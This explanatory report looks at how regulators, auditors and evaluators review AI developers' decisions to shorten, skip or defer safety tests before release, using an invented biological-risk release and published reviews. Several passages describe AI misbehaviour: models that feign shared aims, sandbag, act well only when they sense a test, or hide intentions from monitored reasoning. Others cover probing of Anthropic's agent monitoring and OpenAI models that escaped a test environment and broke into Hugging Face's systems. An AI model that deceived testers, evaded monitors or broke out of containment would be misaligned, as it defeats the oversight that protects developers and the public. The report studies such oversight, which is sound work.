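# Reviewing decisions to cut, skip or defer safety tests of frontier AI models

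## The decisions under review, and who reviews them

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm and whether its safeguards work. These tests take days or weeks, so a company close to its release date sometimes runs fewer than it planned, skips one, or defers one until after release. This can be sensible, because some tests reveal little and delaying a release has drawbacks, but it can also expose people to a risk they had no say in. Regulators, judges and other outsiders then have to work out which it was, usually knowing less than the company did.

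The decisions under review concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "general-purpose" as able to perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The same model can, for example, draft letters and write software. The frontier moves because developers keep overtaking one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its results on a broad set of ability tests are no more than a year behind the best.

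Laws tend to use figures that are easier to check. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* summary. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, starts at 10²⁶ operations and puts further duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Brundage and colleagues grant that such proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also point out that developers now get more of a model's ability from later stages of training and from the computing it does while answering, neither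 of which is counted by a threshold that covers only the initial training.

### From a test result to a decision

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or would cause serious harm, or whether its safeguards hold. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules that covers the dangers they test for, the thresholds at which they act and the safeguards they use. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Developers revise these documents, so a reviewer needs the version in force on the day of the decision.

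Help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks are among the dangers that frameworks list most often, and many also list chemical weapons. In each case, the worry is that someone with bad intentions could get further with the model than without it. Loss of control is different because the model itself acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Some developers test whether the model has abilities that would make this possible, such as copying itself onto other servers or appearing to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. More developers test whether the model can do AI research at the level of a human expert, since that could speed up everything else.

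A developer uses a framework to turn test results into decisions. It describes how harm could come about, then sets the level of ability at which that route to harm becomes realistic. OpenAI's framework, in the extracts that METR collected, has two such levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with access to the right equipment, it could carry a known or novel biological threat through the full process without human intervention. Testers try to establish which level, if any, the model has reached. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys the model. At Critical, it also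 needs them during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

Thresholds of this kind leave a lot to judgment. xAI is one of the few developers to use numbers. It accepted a system for deployment if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. Developers without numerical thresholds need someone to decide whether a set of scores amounts to "meaningful" help, and that person has to rely more on judgment when less testing has been done.

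The errors also have unequal effects. If a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has, the model is released with lighter safeguards than the framework requires, and nobody inside the company has a reason to look again. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call such a miss a false negative. Much of the effort in a good test goes into avoiding false negatives through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get the model to show its full ability.

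Inconclusive test results can also lead companies to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The results then go to whoever decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon as saying that its senior leadership reviews the evaluation of the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". Some developers and researchers want the reasoning set out as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages: the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it goes to the decision-maker. The starting assumption is that the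 system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The simplest argument for a current model is that it could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. That argument depends directly on the tests, so a developer that drops one needs other evidence for the same claim.

### Which decision, and which cut

Public release draws the most attention, but a developer can make at least three other decisions on little evidence. In a hosted release, customers send requests to the developer's own computers, so the developer can monitor how people use the model, restrict it or withdraw it. The developer can also start with a small group of users. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often starts earlier and out of public view. No customer can misuse the model at that point, but it may already be writing code on the company's own systems. OpenAI's framework covers agents (models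 that carry out tasks on their own) even if only its staff use them, as long as they represent a substantial increase in capability.

Continuing to train a model is also a decision, although it may not feel like one to the people doing it. METR notes that even having a model with hazardous abilities is a risk if it could be stolen, and that some forms of deception may be detectable only during training.

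The last of the four is publishing the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies, so publication is effectively irreversible. Tests that would justify a hosted release may therefore be too weak to justify publication. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, testers should try retraining the model for the dangerous task if the company intends to release the weights.

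A developer can cut a test by shortening, skipping or deferring it. Shortening a test means running it with less time or effort than planned, for example by doing fewer runs, using weaker elicitation, or leaving experts too little time to think about the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to interpret results before deployment, and treats a few hours or days, which some past releases allowed, as a sign of hurry. Skipping a test means not running it at all, and deferring it means running it after the step it was meant to inform. If that step is the model's release, a deferred test can still lead the developer to withdraw the model, but it can no longer prevent the release.

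A test can be cut, skipped or deferred only if it was planned, so a reviewer who looked only at departures from the plan would reward the company that planned the fewest tests. Reviewers can also compare a developer's testing with the framework and with what other developers do.

Developers can give several reasons for cutting, skipping or deferring a safety test. A rival's launch is the least comfortable one to give, but the pressure is real. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of testing or sign off early to meet a deadline. Computing power can run short, because tests may need the same chips as training and paying customers. Staff can also run short, because employees must set up secure access for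 outside evaluators and oversee their work, and Charnock and colleagues note that some companies lack people with the experience to do this. Outside testers may also get the model too late. Their time with it before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days.

A developer may instead argue that it would have learned nothing from the test. This is sometimes true, for example when most new models score close to the maximum and one more high score barely distinguishes between them. This reason deserves separate treatment from the others because it is a claim about the evidence, which a specialist can check. A shortage of staff or chips explains why a developer did not run a test, but it does not make the model any safer.

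### Who reviews, and how strictly

An external reviewer is anyone outside the developer who judges its decision. There are four main kinds, and their powers differ sharply.

An independent evaluator tests the model. It gets only the access the developer agrees to give, and it cannot order the developer to do anything. An auditor checks the company's claims and practices against a standard. It can ask for the internal records and interviews that its contract or a law provides for, and it can refuse to give a clean report, but it cannot stop a release. A regulator can demand information and order changes or impose penalties as far as a statute allows. Once someone brings a case, a court can compel evidence, and it can award compensation or forbid conduct where the law gives grounds.

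METR's evaluations show how much the first of these depends on goodwill. METR lists its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership with the developer, and its evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, as having had no company involvement. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on evaluators of closed models, who may worry that publishing an unwelcome finding will lose them access to the next model. Government bodies can be in the same position. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, and does not license the models.

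Nobody on this list routinely approves a release in advance. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Most review therefore happens after release, and the reviewer has to decide how far to second-guess people who knew the model better.

The standard of review is the test that a decision must pass before the reviewer. Suppose a town council lets a bar stay open until two in the morning without waiting for the noise survey that its own officers had planned, and a neighbour objects. If the law allows an appeal to a panel that decides afresh, the panel can order the survey, hear from residents and refuse the licence because it weighs things differently. A more limited panel might ask only whether a sensible council could have granted the licence on what it knew. The council could therefore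 lose before the first panel but win before the second on the same facts.

The panel shows deference when it accepts the council's view on a point it might have decided differently. It can defer on some points and not others. For example, it might trust the council's knowledge of late-night trade but still insist on checking whether anyone measured the noise. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI developer might accept the company's view of which test tasks are realistic, but would have no reason to take its word on how many it ran.

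The neighbour could also go to court and argue that the council acted unlawfully, for instance by ignoring a rule that required the survey. This is judicial review, a court's check on whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge would not normally decide whether the street is too loud. If the neighbour sued the bar over her lost sleep, that would be an ordinary lawsuit, and the court would consider different questions. An AI developer is in the position of the bar. Judicial review covers what a regulator or other public body did about the developer's testing, while a claim against the developer itself is an ordinary lawsuit.

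### The example release

The following case is invented. It has simple numbers so that the same facts can serve for every calculation.

A developer plans to spend six weeks testing a new frontier model for biological risk before release. The first part of the testing is 300 automated runs. In each run, the model attempts a task that stands in for part of the work of making a biological weapon, and a scoring program marks the attempt as a success or a failure. The second part is a trial to find out whether people without specialist training get further with the model's help than without it.

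Then a rival launches a competing model. The developer stops after ten days and 60 automated runs, none of which succeeded. It releases its model through a hosted service and postpones the human trial until 90 days after release.

| | Planned | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Time for testing before release | 42 days | 10 days |
| Automated runs | 300 | 60, with no successes |
| Trial with human novices | Before release | Moved to 90 days after release |
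| Form of release | Hosted service | Hosted service |

The full programme would have delayed release by 32 days (42 minus 10). The developer cut the automated testing to a fifth of the planned runs and deferred the human trial. It has skipped nothing so far, but the deferred trial will become a skipped test if it has not taken place by day 90. The developer has not released the weights and can still restrict or withdraw the service. The order of events suggests that the rival's launch caused the cut, but the order would be the same if the developer had concluded that week that the remaining runs were not worth doing.

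## Getting access and assembling the record

The reviewer's first job is to get access to the example developer's documents and staff, because without both, an outsider can't tell why the company stopped testing.

### What to ask for

Reviewers should first identify which decision they are reviewing, because a launch usually involves several. In the example release, someone stopped the automated runs at 60, someone moved the human trial to day 90, and someone approved the release on the evidence that remained. These may have been different people with different reasons. For each decision, reviewers need the date, the person responsible, the form of release and the exact version of the model. The version matters because developers often keep adjusting a model, and test results for one version may not hold for the next.

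The next document to collect is the test plan as it stood before the pressure arose, which in the example is the last version from before the rival's launch. If staff later cut the plan to 60 runs, a reviewer who saw only the final version would conclude that the developer had run everything it planned. The editing history would show the change.

| Document | What it can establish | What to look for in the example release |
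|---|---|---|
| Test plan, with earlier versions | What the developer meant to test | 300 runs and a human trial before release |
| Log of tests | What staff ran, when, and on which version of the model | 60 runs, plus any that crashed or that staff left out of the count |
| Decision memo | Who approved the release, and on what evidence | Whether the approver knew that 240 runs were missing |
| Dissenting views | What objections staff raised, and what answer they got | Requests from the testing team for more time |
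| Reasons given at the time | Why testing stopped | Messages and meeting notes from the days around the rival's launch |

It helps to read the plan and the log before the memo. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) recommends that reviewers form their own view of an argument's weakest parts before they see the developer's. It also lists what a developer should hand over about each test: the prompts and tools, the success criteria and how the developer chose them, sample run logs, and any steps taken to stop the model from deliberately underperforming. It recommends that the developer also state what evidence would overturn the overall conclusion.

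Evidence of dissent is the hardest to obtain, since people who object to a release may never say so in a formal document. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It was able to interview only one volunteer, and found no substantial inconsistency. One interview is weak evidence about a whole company, but other reviewers could use the same method with more people.

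### Reasons written afterwards

An explanation written after a review has begun deserves less weight than one written before the decision. Someone writing later knows how the release turned out and can guess what the reviewer hopes to hear. Even a sincere writer may remember only the considerations that now look good. Even a sound reason cannot explain why the developer stopped testing if nobody thought of it until after the release.

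Survey answers can also change after follow-up. To judge whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three respondents first said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

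In that review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. While preparing its next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one, according to a summary by METR (2026).

Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This may be right, and the summaries METR saw of the follow-up conversations gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it saw only summaries. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. It did not go back to anyone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely", so corrections could only lower the apparent risk. A reviewer should ask for the original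 answers alongside the revised ones.

A correction that weakens a company's own case can be more credible than the statement it replaces, because the company has little reason to invent it. In 2025 Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. If a late explanation helps the company, the reviewer should look for earlier evidence for it, such as a message sent before the release.

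### Reviewing from published documents

A reviewer can do useful work with almost nothing from the developer. Barrett and colleagues examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm, so lacking either would make it safe. DeepMind cited tests of both.

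Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink. Together, they then checked its scope and logic and drew up a model of the system, including the people meant to oversee it. They worked out ways harm could occur, weighed the test results and looked for counterexamples. Finally, they wrote three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

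The team lacked basic information about the safety case, including whether DeepMind had used it to approve the model or had written it as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the team supplied its own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The team also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

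The team judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. The team also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

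To decide how much rigour to expect, the team rated the criticality of the safety case on three factors:

- **Severity** was at the highest level, because the possible harms included attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Exposure** was substantial even if only DeepMind used the model, and greater if the model worked on products such as Search and Android.
- **Controllability** was uncertain, because scheming is covert by definition and DeepMind had said little about how its oversight worked.

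Together, these factors indicated high criticality. In the car or aircraft industry, a system with a comparable profile would have to meet the strictest requirements, including numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

The same three factors apply to the example release. Severity is high because the tests concern biological weapons. Exposure depends on how many customers the developer admits. Controllability is mixed because the developer can shut down the service but cannot take back instructions a user has already copied. Together, these factors are enough to justify asking for a full record.

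Barrett and colleagues deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's own bias. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which it may never have been meant to support. They also praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. They spent some of their effort reconstructing material that DeepMind might already have had. With closer contact, they say, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before continuing.

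### Reviewing with the developer's help

METR had much closer contact with Anthropic in its three reviews of the company's risk reports. Two of the reviews were about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The other was about the danger that a model could automate scientific research.

| METR's review | Dates | Access | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
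| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one interview | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found several supporting claims weak |
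| Automated research, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Confidential supplement, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups with staff | Agreed that the risk was very low; found the report's evidence inadequate |

METR's main disagreement in the 2025 review was that Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning towards aims Anthropic did not intend without this being obvious from Anthropic's tests, though METR thought this unlikely. In the 2026 sabotage review, its main concern was that Anthropic's tests for such aims might not be sensitive enough, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well only during tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more.

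It also thought that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was the staff survey, whose lowest option was "unlikely", defined as anything below a 50% chance. Employees who put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answer as those who put it at zero.

Both sides revised their documents as they exchanged questions and drafts. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, but the published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report. Private answers could also raise new doubts. In 2026 Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

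METR's agreement with Anthropic on Opus 4.6 rested partly on events after the release. In the research review, METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It changed its answer because of its own test results and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. That is a reasonable way to judge the model but a poor way to judge a decision to skip tests, because the company could not have had months of public use to go on when it decided. A reviewer of the example release should therefore not treat the absence of reported problems in the first 90 days as proof that the developer had enough evidence on day 10.

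### Access on the developer's terms

All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. The terms of the 2026 reviews let the company redact sensitive information and veto publication. Anthropic made little use of these powers. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review and made no redactions in the research review. Because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. METR still wants future agreements to let the company request redactions but not block publication.

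Even a company with a route to outside review may not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Developers have good reasons to limit access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers sometimes need unreleased models, or versions that answer even harmful requests. A leak of either could be dangerous, so OpenAI imposes strict security measures. It also asks testers to sign non-disclosure agreements and approves their publications, to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy.

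The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and they classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. These terms go further than is needed to protect secrets, since a right to redact would do that. OpenAI could also use its right of approval to block an embarrassing finding that contains no secrets. Payment is another possible source of influence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

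METR has a workable way of judging redactions. It asks how much the company removed, whether the stated reason holds up, whether the company's interest outweighs the public's, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. Applying these questions to the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR found that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving public understanding, although the company could have released some information from one of them. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on this, which is still better than having to trust the developer's.

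### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, and usually work in its offices. Inspectors already do something similar in nuclear power and banking. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) argues that developers should start hosting such assessments now.

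The proposed assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board or another oversight body. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what it lets those agents do, and whether its models behave as intended.

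Evaluators on site will come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, and they take up staff time. Companies may also fear legal trouble if an evaluator finds something improper. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervision, limits on what evaluators can take off site, and cooling-off periods before they work elsewhere.

Having an evaluator on site helps a reviewer of cut tests, because the evaluator can ask why the test plan changed as soon as it does, before anyone has had a reason to prepare an explanation. The proposed minimum would not guarantee this, because it does not include testing models for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer and the evaluator would have to agree to add that testing.

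Two embedded assessments had taken place by then. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

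In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Both assessments preceded these pledges, so they offer little evidence of how a permanent arrangement would work or what either company would do if its evaluators objected to a release.

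### Limited time and refused documents

Few people are qualified to do this work, and it is slow. The DeepMind review took six people one day a week for 13 weeks, or about 78 person-days. Working full time, they could in theory have finished in 13 working days, well within the 32 days that the example developer saved, but in practice much of the time goes on waiting for answers. METR's quickest review of a risk report took three weeks, with a cooperative company.

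Reviewers therefore have to choose which omissions to examine in depth. They can start with severity, exposure and controllability, but should also consider whether other evidence bears on the same point. In the example release, the 60 completed runs give some indication of what the missing 240 would have shown. Reviewers should put most of their effort into the human trial, because it was the only planned test of whether novices get further with the model's help and nothing else in the record replaces it.

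A spot check may be enough for the automated runs. The reviewer could pick ten of the 60 entries in the log, ask for the full transcripts and score them again. The reviewer should choose the entries, since the developer would be tempted to offer its tidiest ones.

Reviewers can also check a method without repeating the test. This saves a great deal of effort, but only helps if the developer has run the test. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the computing power or expertise to do the same, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

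Sometimes the developer will refuse to hand over a document. The refusal proves little by itself, because a company may have a good reason for it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the developer should at least state that the document exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. The reviewer can then consider whether the reason for refusing fits the document. Secrecy makes sense for biological test questions, which could help someone build a weapon, but is much harder to justify for the date on a test plan.

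If the developer still refuses to hand over a document, and the reviewer cannot legally compel disclosure, the reviewer should treat whatever the document was meant to prove as unproven and publish the refusal with the developer's stated reason. Otherwise a developer could improve its result by withholding its worst evidence.

Suppose the example developer hands over its plan and log but withholds the decision memo as commercially sensitive. The reviewer can report that the developer completed 60 of 300 planned runs and postponed the human trial, but can't say whether it had a good reason. A developer that wants credit for its reasons will have to show the memo to someone.

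## What a shortened test can still show

Real developers have made cuts like those in the example release, but the published evidence on testing time is incomplete and mixed.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but was giving testers only days with o3, a newer and more capable model. People involved said testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The two figures may not be comparable, since a company can test a model for months while each tester has it for a week.

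METR, one of the outside testers of o3, wrote that it had worked "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. This is not proof that testing time had shrunk. According to a correction later added to the story, which appears in a repost, All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean that it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

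A blogger, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and testers have published. These are some of them:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
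| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

METR had more time to test OpenAI's models in 2025 than in 2024. The testing times listed for 2026 are short, but they come from other testers, so they do not show a trend on their own. Many developers publish no testing times. The blogger compiled the list with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it, so it is worth checking a figure in the original document before relying on it.

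Some testers complained in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it, so they can use up their requests before their time ends.

OpenAI responded in 2025 that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation speeds up running and scoring tests, but it helps much less with recruiting volunteers or working out what a strange result means. This defence would also be awkward for the example developer. If automated runs are quick, it is hard to see why ten days were enough for only 60 of them, and automation would not have replaced the human trial.

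### What the time is for

A tester first has to build the test, or adapt an old one to a new model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has since agreed to let six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months. That is enough time to develop new experiments, but the project concerns models in training and internal use and does not replace the tests before each release.

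Building a test can also cost a lot of money. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would attack serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Testers need time for elicitation. When METR evaluated several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent roughly one workday per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It warned that other scaffolds might make the DeepSeek and Qwen models perform much better.

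Repeat runs matter because a model may fail at a task once and succeed the next time. Charnock and colleagues suggest a partial substitute. If the developer lets testers see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, testers can measure its performance more precisely from fewer runs. A developer that cannot give testers more time could give them this access.

Human trials take longer still, but they can reveal what automated runs miss. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on research problems with the model. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how original its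 ideas were. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their results. A developer in a hurry would have no time to fix the software and run the trial again.

Finally, someone has to read the transcripts. A model may have cheated, or the scoring program may have marked a correct answer as wrong.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that outside testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, using public tests and basic prompts, and usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. With longer access they can do both, but the developer may change the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one they tested. The example developer's ten days of testing fall at the short end of this range, but its own staff had presumably built the tests already, while an outside tester would have had to start from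 nothing.

### What 60 failures can show

The 60 completed runs still contain information, and a reviewer can calculate how much. If the model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long row of failures is therefore unsurprising if *p* is tiny, but unlikely if *p* is larger.

The usual cut-off is the value of *p* at which such a row of failures would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

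*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 4.9% for 60 runs and would have been about 1.0% for the planned 300. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answers.

The bound means that a model with a success rate above 4.9% would fail 60 times in a row less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the model succeeds 4.9% of the time, since the true rate could be zero. It also does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 4.9%, because that chance would also depend on what was known before the test.

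A user who keeps trying may succeed even if the success rate per attempt, *p*, is low. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 99% if *p* is 4.9%, the upper bound for 60 runs, and about 63% at the bound for 300. These are the worst cases that each test could not rule out, and a user who cannot tell a good answer from the bad ones would gain less than the figures suggest. Even so, the full set of runs would not have shown that the model was safe against a persistent user.

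It helps to turn the calculation round and ask how often each test would have missed a model that really could do the task.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 60 runs | Chance of no success in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 2% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% |

The cut matters most for success rates of around 1% or 2%, which the planned test would probably have caught but the shortened one could easily have missed. Both tests would very likely have caught a 5% success rate and would probably have missed a rate of 0.1%.

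These figures all assume that the runs were independent. Suppose the 60 runs were ten attempts at each of six tasks, and that the model either always or never succeeds at a given task. The developer would then have only six separate observations, and the upper bound would be 39%. The reviewer should therefore ask how many different tasks the 60 runs covered, and who chose them. Tasks drawn at random from the full 300 are a fair sample, but if the developer began with the easy-to-run tasks and never reached the difficult ones, the calculation applies only to the tasks it reached.

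Scoring errors weaken the result too. If the program detects only four in five real successes, the bound for 60 runs rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

Many published tests use far fewer runs. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing report Anthropic published with the model, describes two biological design tests with eight attempts per model in each condition. Eight attempts can be informative there because each is scored on a scale. If each attempt could only succeed or fail, eight failures would leave an upper bound of 31% on the success rate.

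### Why more runs cannot repair a weak test

The upper bound holds only for the prompts, tools and time limits that the testers used. The example model might succeed once in 1,000 attempts with a plain prompt, but once in five when a specialist has built good tools for it. There would be about a three in four chance that all 300 planned runs with the plain prompt failed, in which case the developer would report an upper bound of 1%. That bound would be correct for the plain prompt but far below the 20% success rate with the tools. Ten runs with the tools would have an 89% chance of producing at least one success.

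A developer with only ten days to test might do better to spend most of them on elicitation and run fewer attempts, because 60 careful runs can be stronger evidence than 300 hasty ones. The reviewer should ask how the staff divided their time.

Small choices in the set-up can affect the score. Anthropic ran one of the Opus 5 cyber tests in two versions. In the first, the model could stop at any point, and in the second, the software prompted it once more to keep trying if it stopped early without full success. The average score rose slightly, from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16.

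Limits on running time can also go out of date. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a reader asked why METR had let o3 use up to 16 million tokens (small chunks of text) per run and an older Claude model only 2 million. A METR employee replied that METR had originally chosen 2 million as a limit high enough not to hold models back. He did not expect a higher limit to improve results much, but called the choice "possibly outdated by now". A developer that reuses last year's settings to save time could get results that reflect those settings rather than the model's abilities.

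Evaluation awareness causes a different problem. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, 300 runs show only how it behaves in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

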